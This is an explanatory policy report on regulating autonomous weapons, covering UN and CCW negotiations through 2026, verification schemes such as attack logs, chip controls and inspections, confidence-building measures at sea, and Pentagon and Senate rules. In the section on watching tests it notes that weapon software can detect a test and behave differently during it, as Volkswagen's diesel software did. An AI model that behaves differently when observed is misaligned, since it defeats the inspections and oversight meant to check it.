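| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Move on to negotiations | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The UN General Assembly's requests became more demanding, while the majority voting for its resolutions stayed about the same size. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements only "with a view to future negotiations". The United States changed its position the most, voting for the first two resolutions under President Biden and against the next two under President Trump. China abstained in 2023 and 2026.

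Support also grew inside the CCW. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW expert group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026. Many of the newcomers were African states that joined together.

### The weakened report of September 2026

The expert group held its last session in the week ending 4 September. Its draft was already weaker than the ICRC wanted. By August it had lost a rule restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and it did not ban targeting people. It still prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit, and it described in some detail how people should exercise judgement and control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, arguing that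 anything less would undo years of progress.

On the last day, diplomats told Le Poidevin of Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put an agreement in doubt. The group reached consensus that night on a thinner text. According to the UN transcript, the Austrian delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In the ICRC's view, the final text mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. The text left out the ban on unpredictable weapons, which had wide support.

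The report says users should limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and make sure they can stop the weapon where feasible. It also calls for measures against biased data and automation bias, and states that people can't transfer responsibility to a machine.

The working definition was perhaps the most useful thing to survive. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, but not those for which people have chosen the specific target and the time of attack. According to the UN transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on 4 September that the test is what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had rejected proposals to judge a weapon by its purpose. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on what it "is intended to" engage. A drone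 with a switchable autonomous mode could therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive but autonomous under the group's definition.

The definition is not settled, though. Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating for the record that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It added that control and human judgement did not require constant direct control over a weapon. China and the United States accepted the definition only as a working one that a later text need not adopt.

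### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Review Conference had three proposals to consider when it opened in Geneva on 16 November. The United States wanted five years to write a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Mexico, Brazil and four other states wanted a draft protocol within a year, after 25 days of talks. The main proposal in the conference papers was for a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks a year.

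*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. By the midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so delegates who wanted a treaty kept offering weaker wording in the hope of agreement.

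| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument that is partly binding and presumed to be a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
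| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that allowed any negotiations. The meeting was closed, Løvold favours a treaty, and the official document doesn't name the states that objected, so it is hard to be sure who removed which words. Russia seems to have forced the last changes, but the United States had opposed a binding mandate from the start, so the mandate might have failed even if Russia had been flexible.

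The change of noun in the CCW's mandate mattered more than the change of verb. In 2019, at Russia's own suggestion, the General Assembly created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. The CCW's mandate, by contrast, names only an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a political declaration or a handbook.

### What the 2028 mandate leaves open

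The official final document gives the expert group two years to write the instrument itself rather than a list of elements for one. According to 日本時事新聞, the group must set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, consider measures to help states implement those laws, and examine whether the law needs codifying or developing further. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. The UN estimated that ten days of meetings would cost $348,700.

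In 2028 the group is to report to the CCW's parties and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The mandate doesn't require the text to prohibit anything, and it doesn't settle what happens if the group can't agree on a recommendation. Both the group and the parties decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

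*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a statement from the Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, calling the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The Swiss have a point, since a mandate to write an instrument is better than another mandate to list its possible contents. But Guterres wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the CCW's member states haven't agreed to begin negotiating one. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force after its adoption. At that pace, even a protocol adopted in November 2028 would not take effect until about mid-2031.

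### The case against new law

The claim that existing law is enough is partly right. The laws of war already forbid attacks that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a machine carries them out. No treaty on autonomous weapons would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people ordered it. A new text that merely repeats existing law would achieve little, and much of the September report does merely repeat it.

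But existing law leaves each state to judge how reliable a weapon must be. If 80 percent of a detector's alarms are correct, one government's lawyers might approve it for use near a village and another's might not, and neither would have to publish the reasons. Austria warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches". Specific rules, such as a ban on targeting people, would settle some of these disputes in advance. The laws of war also protect people once fighting has begun but barely address arms races or surprise attack, so a state that cares about those dangers can't rely on them.

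The second objection is that a treaty would lead to more civilian deaths by restricting precise weapons. This is plausible, because a drone that recognises a tank may do less damage around it than a barrage of artillery shells. However, nearly all the measured improvement in accuracy comes from terminal guidance, where a person has already chosen the target. The September definition excludes those weapons, as would most proposed treaties. The two-tier approach would also allow weapons that seek out tanks if they are predictable enough. The objection is strong against a full ban. To apply it to the other proposals, its supporters would need to show that machines that choose their own targets harm fewer civilians than guided weapons under human command, and nobody has published such a comparison from a real war.

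Opponents also expect rivals to cheat, and checking compliance would be difficult. The harm from cheating would depend on what the treaty banned. If the United States gave up every autonomous weapon and China secretly kept swarms that could sink ships, the United States might lose a war over Taiwan. A ban on only palm-sized drones that hunt people would be less risky, because American forces could still respond to Chinese cheating with aircraft, missiles and piloted drones. A narrow ban therefore requires much less trust than a broad one. States could also reserve the right to withdraw if a rival broke the rules.

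The American point about flexibility is more practical, because machine learning changes quickly and states may need ten years to amend a treaty. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of the main text, perhaps by putting them in an annex that experts update. The argument is weaker against rules about effects and targets, since better neural networks wouldn't make a ban on machines that hunt people obsolete.

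### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The UN General Assembly can start treaty talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, or a group of willing states can hold its own conference. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will now have to leave the CCW. A majority could then adopt the rules that were dropped to reach consensus, including a ban on targeting people.

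A treaty made outside the CCW would probably lack the states that matter most for arms racing. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against even a resolution that asked the CCW to negotiate, and China abstained. India has long wanted the talks to stay in the CCW, so the treaty probably wouldn't restrain the rivalry between India and Pakistan either. Not all of the 163 states that voted for the 2026 resolution support a treaty made elsewhere. Some voted for it because it kept the subject in the CCW.

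Japan's dilemma shows why an ally of the United States might hesitate to join a treaty. In 2024 Tokyo said it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons without any human involvement, but it wanted "effective rules" that included the countries with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. States close to Russia have similar worries. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

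Such a treaty could still reduce harm to civilians. France, Germany, Italy and Sweden have large arms industries and were among the 44 states in the 2025 paper. If they joined, their companies could no longer make or export the banned weapons. Members could also refuse to let an ally launch such weapons from bases on their territory, which would matter to the United States in Europe. These effects would be strongest for small anti-personnel drones, because buyers with little industry depend on foreign parts, and weakest for the weapons that the United States, China and Russia build for use against each other.

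Leaving the CCW altogether would mean losing one of the few places where all three discuss these weapons with the states that want to ban them. But governments can stay in it and prepare a separate treaty while the expert group meets in 2027 and 2028. Russia dislikes talks in other forums, so a credible plan for them might make it more flexible in Geneva. Such a plan would have less effect on Washington, which could ignore a treaty it hadn't joined, unless European allies were ready to sign.

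## Whether limits could be verified or enforced

Suppose an army has two drones that differ only in their software. One attacks only after a pilot approves the target, and the other chooses its own targets. An inspector could not tell them apart from the outside. Reading the code would show only what was installed that day, and the army could update the piloted drone overnight to choose its own targets too.

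Nobody has an instrument for software comparable to the one inspectors used to tell lookalike missiles apart under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors checked compliance by measuring the neutrons coming from each missile. The pattern differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

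### How much inspection a state can accept

Two rivals that agreed to build fewer weapons could keep the same balance of power for less money, but such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war. A workable deal has to reveal enough to catch cheating without exposing the inspected state to attack.

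A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements can conflict. Let G be what a government would gain by cheating undetected, and L what it would lose if caught. Cheating stops paying when the chance of detection reaches:

G / (G + L)

Suppose a government would gain 30 units from cheating undetected and lose 10 if caught. To deter it, inspections must catch cheating at least 75 percent of the time. If the government refuses any inspection that would catch it more than 60 percent of the time, because a more thorough one would expose its air defences, no deal is possible. A deal could become possible if someone invented a less revealing way to inspect, or if cheating became less valuable. If the gain fell to 10, a 50 percent chance of detection would be enough.

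Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a state that feared exposure. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, largely because Saddam Hussein thought the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him. His fear had some basis. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

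The INF talks, by contrast, produced an agreement on inspections. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. The final treaty allowed much narrower access, including a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The agreement is weaker evidence for narrow inspections than it looks, because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks and wanted better relations with Washington.

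In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 military technologies to find which make this conflict worst. They compare how easily an observer can tell the military version of each technology from the civilian one, and how widely armies and economies use it. Wide use makes inspections riskier because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
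|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects | Warships: limits possible, mostly without inspections |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear technology: limits possible with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites: a "dead zone" |

Of the five technologies in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, only biotechnology has a major arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty has no formal verification and states have notoriously violated it, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Vaynman and Volpe treat the treaty's weakness as support for their theory. This is reasonable, but a theory that is consistent with both missing treaties and weak ones is hard to prove wrong, and five cases are a small sample.

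To verify limits on autonomous weapons, inspectors must make two distinctions. They must first tell a military drone from a civilian one, which is easy for a large submarine drone and hard for a quadcopter. They must then tell an autonomous weapon from an otherwise identical piloted one, which is hard for both kinds of drone. The technology is also widespread. By 2021, an estimated 48 Chinese universities and 45 companies were working on uncrewed or autonomous undersea vehicles, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, and a city government was advertising dozens of models for both civilian and military use.

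Letting inspectors examine the software would be unusually dangerous for its owner. An inspector who studied a drone's detector could work out which camouflage defeats it, as Thys and colleagues did with their printed patch. Piloted drones that the treaty allowed might use the same detector, and the camouflage would then work against them too.

### Records of who approved each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose to check attacks afterwards instead of checking weapons beforehand. An attack by a piloted drone would involve these steps:

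1. The control station records what the operator saw, which commands the operator gave, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and who was in charge. The army keeps this record.
2. Software turns the record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time of the command. A second box on the drone receives a copy and notes when the weapon fired.
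4. An international organisation collects the hashes during routine inspections.
5. The organisation later asks for the full records of some attacks, chosen at random or because they looked suspicious, and computes the hashes again. If they match, nobody has altered the records.

A missing attack record, or a shot fired before the operator's command, would suggest that the drone had acted alone. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) adds other warning signs, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could control. The verifying organisation might wait months before asking for records, so that the enemy would learn nothing useful during the fighting. Altmann expects the cost of keeping these records to be negligible because armies already record their remotely controlled attacks.

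Random checks could detect even rare violations. If 1 percent of a country's attacks broke the rule, checking 300 of them at random would turn up at least one violation about 95 percent of the time. But this works only if each illegal attack leaves a record that looks illegal. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record, but it doesn't prove that anyone made a real decision, so an operator who approved everything the software suggested would still leave flawless records. The checks would also miss any weapon that the army never registered, because it would leave no records.

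Single-use drones are harder to verify because they destroy their own data recorders. Altmann proposes that they transmit their data just before impact, but concedes that the rules for such weapons still need work. Jamming would block that transmission. A pilot who locked on to a target from a kilometre away could record that choice before losing the link, but nobody could then prove that the drone had hit that target.

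The scheme also cannot detect an autonomous mode until it is used, so a swarm built for a surprise attack would produce its first illegal record on the day of the attack. Gubrud and Altmann accept that weapons of strategic concern may need stronger measures. The logs they propose are therefore much better suited to rules that protect civilians than to limits meant to keep a crisis stable.

### Inspecting code and chips

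*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes software inspections as a weak solution unless someone solves the problem of later updates. A state could install prohibited software after the inspectors leave, without having to build new weapons as it would to cheat on a missile treaty. Altmann calls it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone can't attack by itself.

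Cryptography might reduce the loss of secrets, because a computer can produce a mathematical proof that it ran an approved program without revealing the program. But producing the proof is slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an experiment in which proving a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds. A drone's detector is far smaller, but it may have to process 30 images a second. The proof also would not rule out another program stored in the drone's memory for later use.

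Another idea is to build the rule into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with a tamper-resistant security processor that could report what the chip was doing or block forbidden uses. In a drone, the processor might require a person's approval for each attack. Rival countries could each supply a security processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also test a random one in every thousand finished devices. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of the altered ones. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be about 10 percent.

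Aarne and Petrie call the use of such chips in weapons "still quite speculative". A state could stop reporting at any moment, and in a war its mechanics could replace the chip with an ordinary one. The replacement would be cheap and quick in a small drone whose computer costs a few hundred dollars. The idea is more plausible for a submarine drone or an uncrewed jet, where the main computer may be much harder to replace.

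### Watching tests and behaviour

Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials in autonomous mode, and that large-scale trials would be hard to hide. A satellite could photograph a thousand drones over a test range, but the pictures would not show whether pilots were choosing the targets. Developers can also test a target detector indoors on recorded footage, or in a legal drone that uses it only for terminal guidance. Watching tests would probably reveal a large swarm programme but miss an autonomous mode added to an ordinary drone.

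A state could invite inspectors to watch a test of whether a drone fires without approval. This would catch careless violations but not deliberate ones, because software can be written to detect a test and behave differently during it. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests and pollute far more on the road.

Rules about observable behaviour avoid some of these problems. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states agree on how autonomous ships should act near other vessels. A captain can see whether a drone boat keeps its distance, whatever software it runs. Such rules could prevent some accidental clashes. Vaynman and Volpe also favour governing behaviour where governments cannot verify limits on capabilities, but concede that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

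### Counting weapons

The simplest solution to the problem of the two drones is to count both. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limits on features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, range or payload. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, including piloted ones. Cold War treaties similarly banned or limited whole classes of missiles, so that nobody had to check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

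Militaries probably depend too much on small drones to accept limits on them. Ukraine, for example, relies on them to hold its front. Counting them would also be nearly impossible, since a soldier can strap a grenade to a civilian quadcopter.

A cap on larger weapons, such as uncrewed jets, submarine drones and long-range loitering munitions, looks more workable. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit above zero is easier to verify than a complete ban, because a small violation matters less. A hundred hidden weapons would double a force limited to 100 but add only 1 percent to a force limited to 10,000. Larger weapons are also the most useful in a first strike, so capping them would do more for crisis stability than most of the rules under discussion in Geneva.

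But counting deployed weapons could make them easier to attack. If an army had spread its loitering munitions over hundreds of trucks, an inspector who found them all would have a list of targets. Inspectors could avoid this by counting the weapons as they left the factory, if there were only a few factories. Under a similar arrangement in the INF Treaty, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile plant.

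### Lasers, mines and battleships

States have respected the 1995 ban on blinding lasers even though the treaty has no procedure for checking compliance. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the ban's narrowness. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows "dazzlers" that blind them temporarily, which are nearly as useful in battle. States therefore had so little to gain from breaking the ban that hardly any detection was necessary.

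The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires members to destroy their stocks and report on their progress, but they face no routine inspections. Gubrud and Altmann describe a monitoring group run by non-governmental organisations as the treaty's real verification system. Mines also leave evidence, because they stay in the ground and injure people for years. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five members near Russia openly decided to leave in 2025 because they had grown more afraid of an invasion and so valued mines more. Better inspections would not have changed how much they valued mines.

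The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 are the best precedent for limiting weapons that mattered a great deal. They capped the size and guns of large warships and the total tonnage of each fleet. The treaties did without inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and journalists could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns.

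The naval limits held for more than a decade, although navies put more effort into cruisers, whose numbers the 1922 treaty did not limit. The limits collapsed in the mid-1930s after Japan, which wanted equality with Britain and the United States, gave notice that it would withdraw.

The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors might have been able to enforce a limit, but Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material were so low that a minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Small drones resemble those aircraft far more than they resemble battleships, while large drone ships and submarines fall in between.

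### Punishing a cheat

Detection deters cheating only if violations have consequences. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has had little to do with its success. States have mostly complied because they feared their enemies would respond in kind. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all said they would stop observing the 1925 ban on poison gas if an enemy broke it.

Retaliation in kind could be unusually quick for autonomous weapons. If China switched on a forbidden autonomous mode, the United States could do the same with a software update, and China's advantage might last only days. That would reduce the temptation to cheat. But each side would need to keep the forbidden software ready, so the treaty would restrain use much more than development. The threat of retaliation would also fail against a surprise attack that destroyed the drones needed to carry it out.

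Governments may not want to accuse each other of violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that none has ever taken place. The political setting is also worse than it was for the Cold War treaties. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

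### Controlling the chips

If governments can't inspect the weapons, they could try to restrict parts such as leading AI chips, which come from a few factories that depend on equipment from a few countries. Scharre and Lamberth cite the example of the United States cutting off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced Taiwanese-made chips in 2020.

The V-Bat, a drone from the American company Shield AI that can fly in swarms, shows how little computing power a weapon needs. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that its autonomy requires about 100 trillion operations per second, which a small Nvidia module called the Jetson Orin NX can supply. A 2023 American export rule set its main threshold at 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. At eight bits, the module scores at most 800, a sixth of the threshold.

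The United States has revised its chip rules several times since. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on selling China some data-centre chips far more powerful than the Jetson. These changes hardly affect drones, because rules written for data centres don't cover small modules like the Jetson. A threshold low enough to restrict the Jetson would also restrict chips for delivery robots, farm machines and security cameras. China could probably make its own version anyway, because the Jetson uses a Samsung manufacturing process from 2018 and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC already advertises a comparable one.

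Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia modules in Russia's Molniya drone and S-71M cruise missile, even though the United States has restricted exports of nearly all such electronics to Russia since 2022. The restrictions may have made the modules scarcer or more expensive, but did not keep them out of weapons.

Chip controls have a better chance of slowing software that needs a data centre, such as large language models that help military staff plan operations. But Scharre and Lamberth warn that cutting off a country's access to chips gives it a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

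### Training data and civilian research

Anyone can download an object detector, but battlefield footage is scarce. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think good military training data will be a tighter constraint on autonomous weapons than chips or algorithms. They would rather governments protect those datasets and the models trained on them than restrict AI research in general.

Keeping training data secret could slow the spread of good targeting software to armed groups and smaller states. It would do little to restrain the major powers, which can film their own exercises and wars or get footage from friendly countries, as American companies do from Ukraine. Data is also easy to copy, so a single leak could undo years of secrecy.

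Controls on knowledge would mostly affect people who have nothing to do with weapons, because the methods that help a drone follow a truck also help a car avoid a cyclist. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments will block publications, restrict researchers' travel and extend export controls from chips to software. The United States has already refused visas to some Chinese researchers and blacklisted several Chinese universities for work on AI weapons.

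In the 1950s the United States expelled Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, on suspicion of communist sympathies. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

AI researchers have an interest in keeping their field open, and much of the harm they describe is a forecast. Some restrictions may be justified, such as those on a laboratory that designs targeting software for a rival's army. But a treaty that relied on attack records or counts of large drones would not require limits on publishing or travel. A government is more tempted to impose those limits when rivals refuse inspections, because it can do so without anyone else's consent.

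## Restraint without a treaty

Rivals can make accidents less likely without limiting their weapons by using confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification or dialogue that lower the risk of misunderstanding. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, groups possible measures for military AI into four kinds: sharing information, admitting observers, setting rules for how forces behave near each other, and restricting where or how they operate.

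The idea took hold after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. Both accepted that they might fight one day, but they wanted to avoid starting a war by mistake.

Most of these measures concern visible conduct, so they avoid the problems of inspecting software or counting drones. They also carry little risk if the rival breaks its word. A government is no worse off if its rival doesn't answer a hotline call, but it might lose a war if it scrapped its swarms and the rival kept its own.

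Agreements to limit military clashes have a mixed record. India and China agreed in 1996 and 2005 to restrict the use of firearms near their disputed border. In June 2020 their soldiers fought there with clubs and stones, and at least 24 died. The agreements did not prevent the clash, but CNAS thinks they probably kept the death toll down. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet dangerous encounters continued. Such measures help when both sides want to avoid a collision, but much less when one side uses the risk of a collision to drive the other away.

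### Rules for machines that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks and set up regular meetings where the two navies reviewed what had gone wrong. Many officers credited it with making incidents rarer, although relations were also improving at the time. The agreement could not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988, but nobody fired.

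Scharre and Horowitz propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model. A human captain knows roughly what an order like "defend our claims, but don't start a war" means in a situation nobody foresaw, while a machine does what its programmers prepared it to do. When the machine does something alarming, the other side can't tell whether a government intended it.

The agreement would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other forces, and states would tell each other about deployments in disputed areas. Two optional additions look harder. States could mark their machines with lights or radio signals that show how autonomous each one is, but false signals would be easy to send. They could also keep autonomous machines out of certain waters, but disputed waters need such a rule most, and staying out of them might look like giving up a claim.

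A state could also act alone by announcing that its machines will fire only if fired upon. CNAS suggests that if every state did this, the result could be stable. That seems too hopeful if the machines detect attacks without human confirmation. Suppose two navies' machines meet 5,000 times a year, and in each meeting each machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking something harmless for an attack. The chance that at least one machine fires by mistake in a year is then about 63 percent. In the border incident described earlier, both sides' weapons followed a similar rule. The promise works much better if a person confirms that the other side has fired before a machine fires back.

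### What might follow a collision

Suppose an American and a Chinese armed drone boat collide at night in the South China Sea, and one of them sinks. In plain words, an agreement might require the following:

1. The surviving boat holds its fire and moves two kilometres away. No machine on either side treats a collision as an attack.
2. Within 15 minutes, duty officers speak on a line that both navies staff day and night. Each states whether a person or software was steering, and whether the radio link had failed.
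3. For 24 hours, neither side sends more armed uncrewed vehicles within 20 kilometres. The owner may recover the wreck, and the other side leaves it alone.
4. Both navies preserve their records of the ten minutes before the collision. Within three days they exchange courses, speeds and warning signals, but no software or camera footage.
5. Officers meet within a month to discuss what each side will change.

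Radar could confirm the distances, but nobody could verify the answers given by telephone. A government that had ordered a ramming would probably call it a malfunction. Still, even a doubtful explanation can help if both governments want to avoid escalation.

The rule about the wreck would be the hardest to keep, because a rival's software is valuable. In December 2016 a Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea as its mother ship was about to recover it. China returned the drone five days later, which gave it ample time to copy any stored data.

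Some machines would be out of contact when the officers agreed to pause. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, which British and American troops fought because news of the peace treaty had not reached them. States could require armed machines to stop attacking after a set number of hours without contact. That rule is reasonable for a peacetime patrol, but in a war it would let an enemy disarm the machines by jamming their communications.

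There is some Chinese interest in an agreement. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued for US-Chinese confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as a model. A suitable forum exists, since American and Chinese officers met in Hawaii in November 2025 for talks under their 1998 maritime agreement.

### Declarations and summits

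In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and released a final text that November. Endorsing states promise to review weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, train users, test systems for clearly defined purposes and keep the ability to switch them off. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't prohibit any weapon. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

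A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in the Netherlands the same month. Each summit produced a non-binding text.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes | No (not invited) |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present | No | No | No |

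The A Coruña text made few demands. It affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine endorsed it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

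In 2023 the United States had asked other countries to make much the same promises, so its refusal probably reflects the Trump administration's dislike of international commitments on AI more than any objection to the content. Washington doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the Political Declaration. But the declaration depended on American officials to recruit new members and organise meetings, so it matters much less if the United States has lost interest.

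The narrowest commitment involves the two most important states, the United States and China. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. CNAS had argued in 2021 that states would mostly sign such a pledge only if it matched their existing plans, so cheating would gain them little.

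The Lima statement doesn't cover conventional weapons, or the warning systems and advisory software that could mislead a president. It created no body to follow up on it. American and Chinese officials had held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025. As far as is known, neither government has publicly renounced the statement, but it is unclear how much of the Geneva channel survives under Trump. Russia has made no equivalent promise.

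### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

National rules can restrain a military even if no rival copies them. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, whose definitions of autonomous weapons came up earlier, also sets out an approval process:

1. **Sorting.** Officials decide whether the weapon needs senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons don't, and neither do certain supervised defences, such as a gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles.
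2. **Before development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the design. They check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish the attack within the intended time and area, and that there is a test plan and an early legal review.
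3. **Before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The three officials check the test results, the training and the controls, and lawyers review the weapon again.
4. **After changes.** A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so much that the basis for the approval no longer holds.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive all of this except the legal review. The waiver makes sense for an army under attack, but officials are also most tempted to field a weapon too early when the need is urgent.

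The process doesn't forbid any type of weapon, so senior officials can approve anything they consider lawful and well tested. The last step relies on someone deciding that a software update is substantial. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive on its own, as in its 2026 revision, which is still unpublished.

### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress could make the process harder to change by putting it into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence policy bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft would write the directive's reviews into law and clarify what human judgment requires. Weapons would have to allow supervision, include a way to stop an attack, allow manual control if something fails, and record the data and logic behind each choice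 of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures and near misses.

The records may be the most useful part. They resemble the logs that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for checking compliance with a treaty, but the Pentagon would not have to share them with a rival.

The demand for supervision is harder to interpret. A strict reading could exclude any drone built to keep fighting when jamming cuts its link, but under a loose reading a commander could comply by choosing the area and the time limit before launch.

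The draft would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would put the American commitment in the Lima statement into law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the draft would not do so. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes another clause as essentially a ban on lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive already sets that standard, so the clause would be much weaker than a ban on autonomous weapons.

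The draft encourages the Pentagon to use more autonomous weapons. The committee took most of the draft's language from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight.

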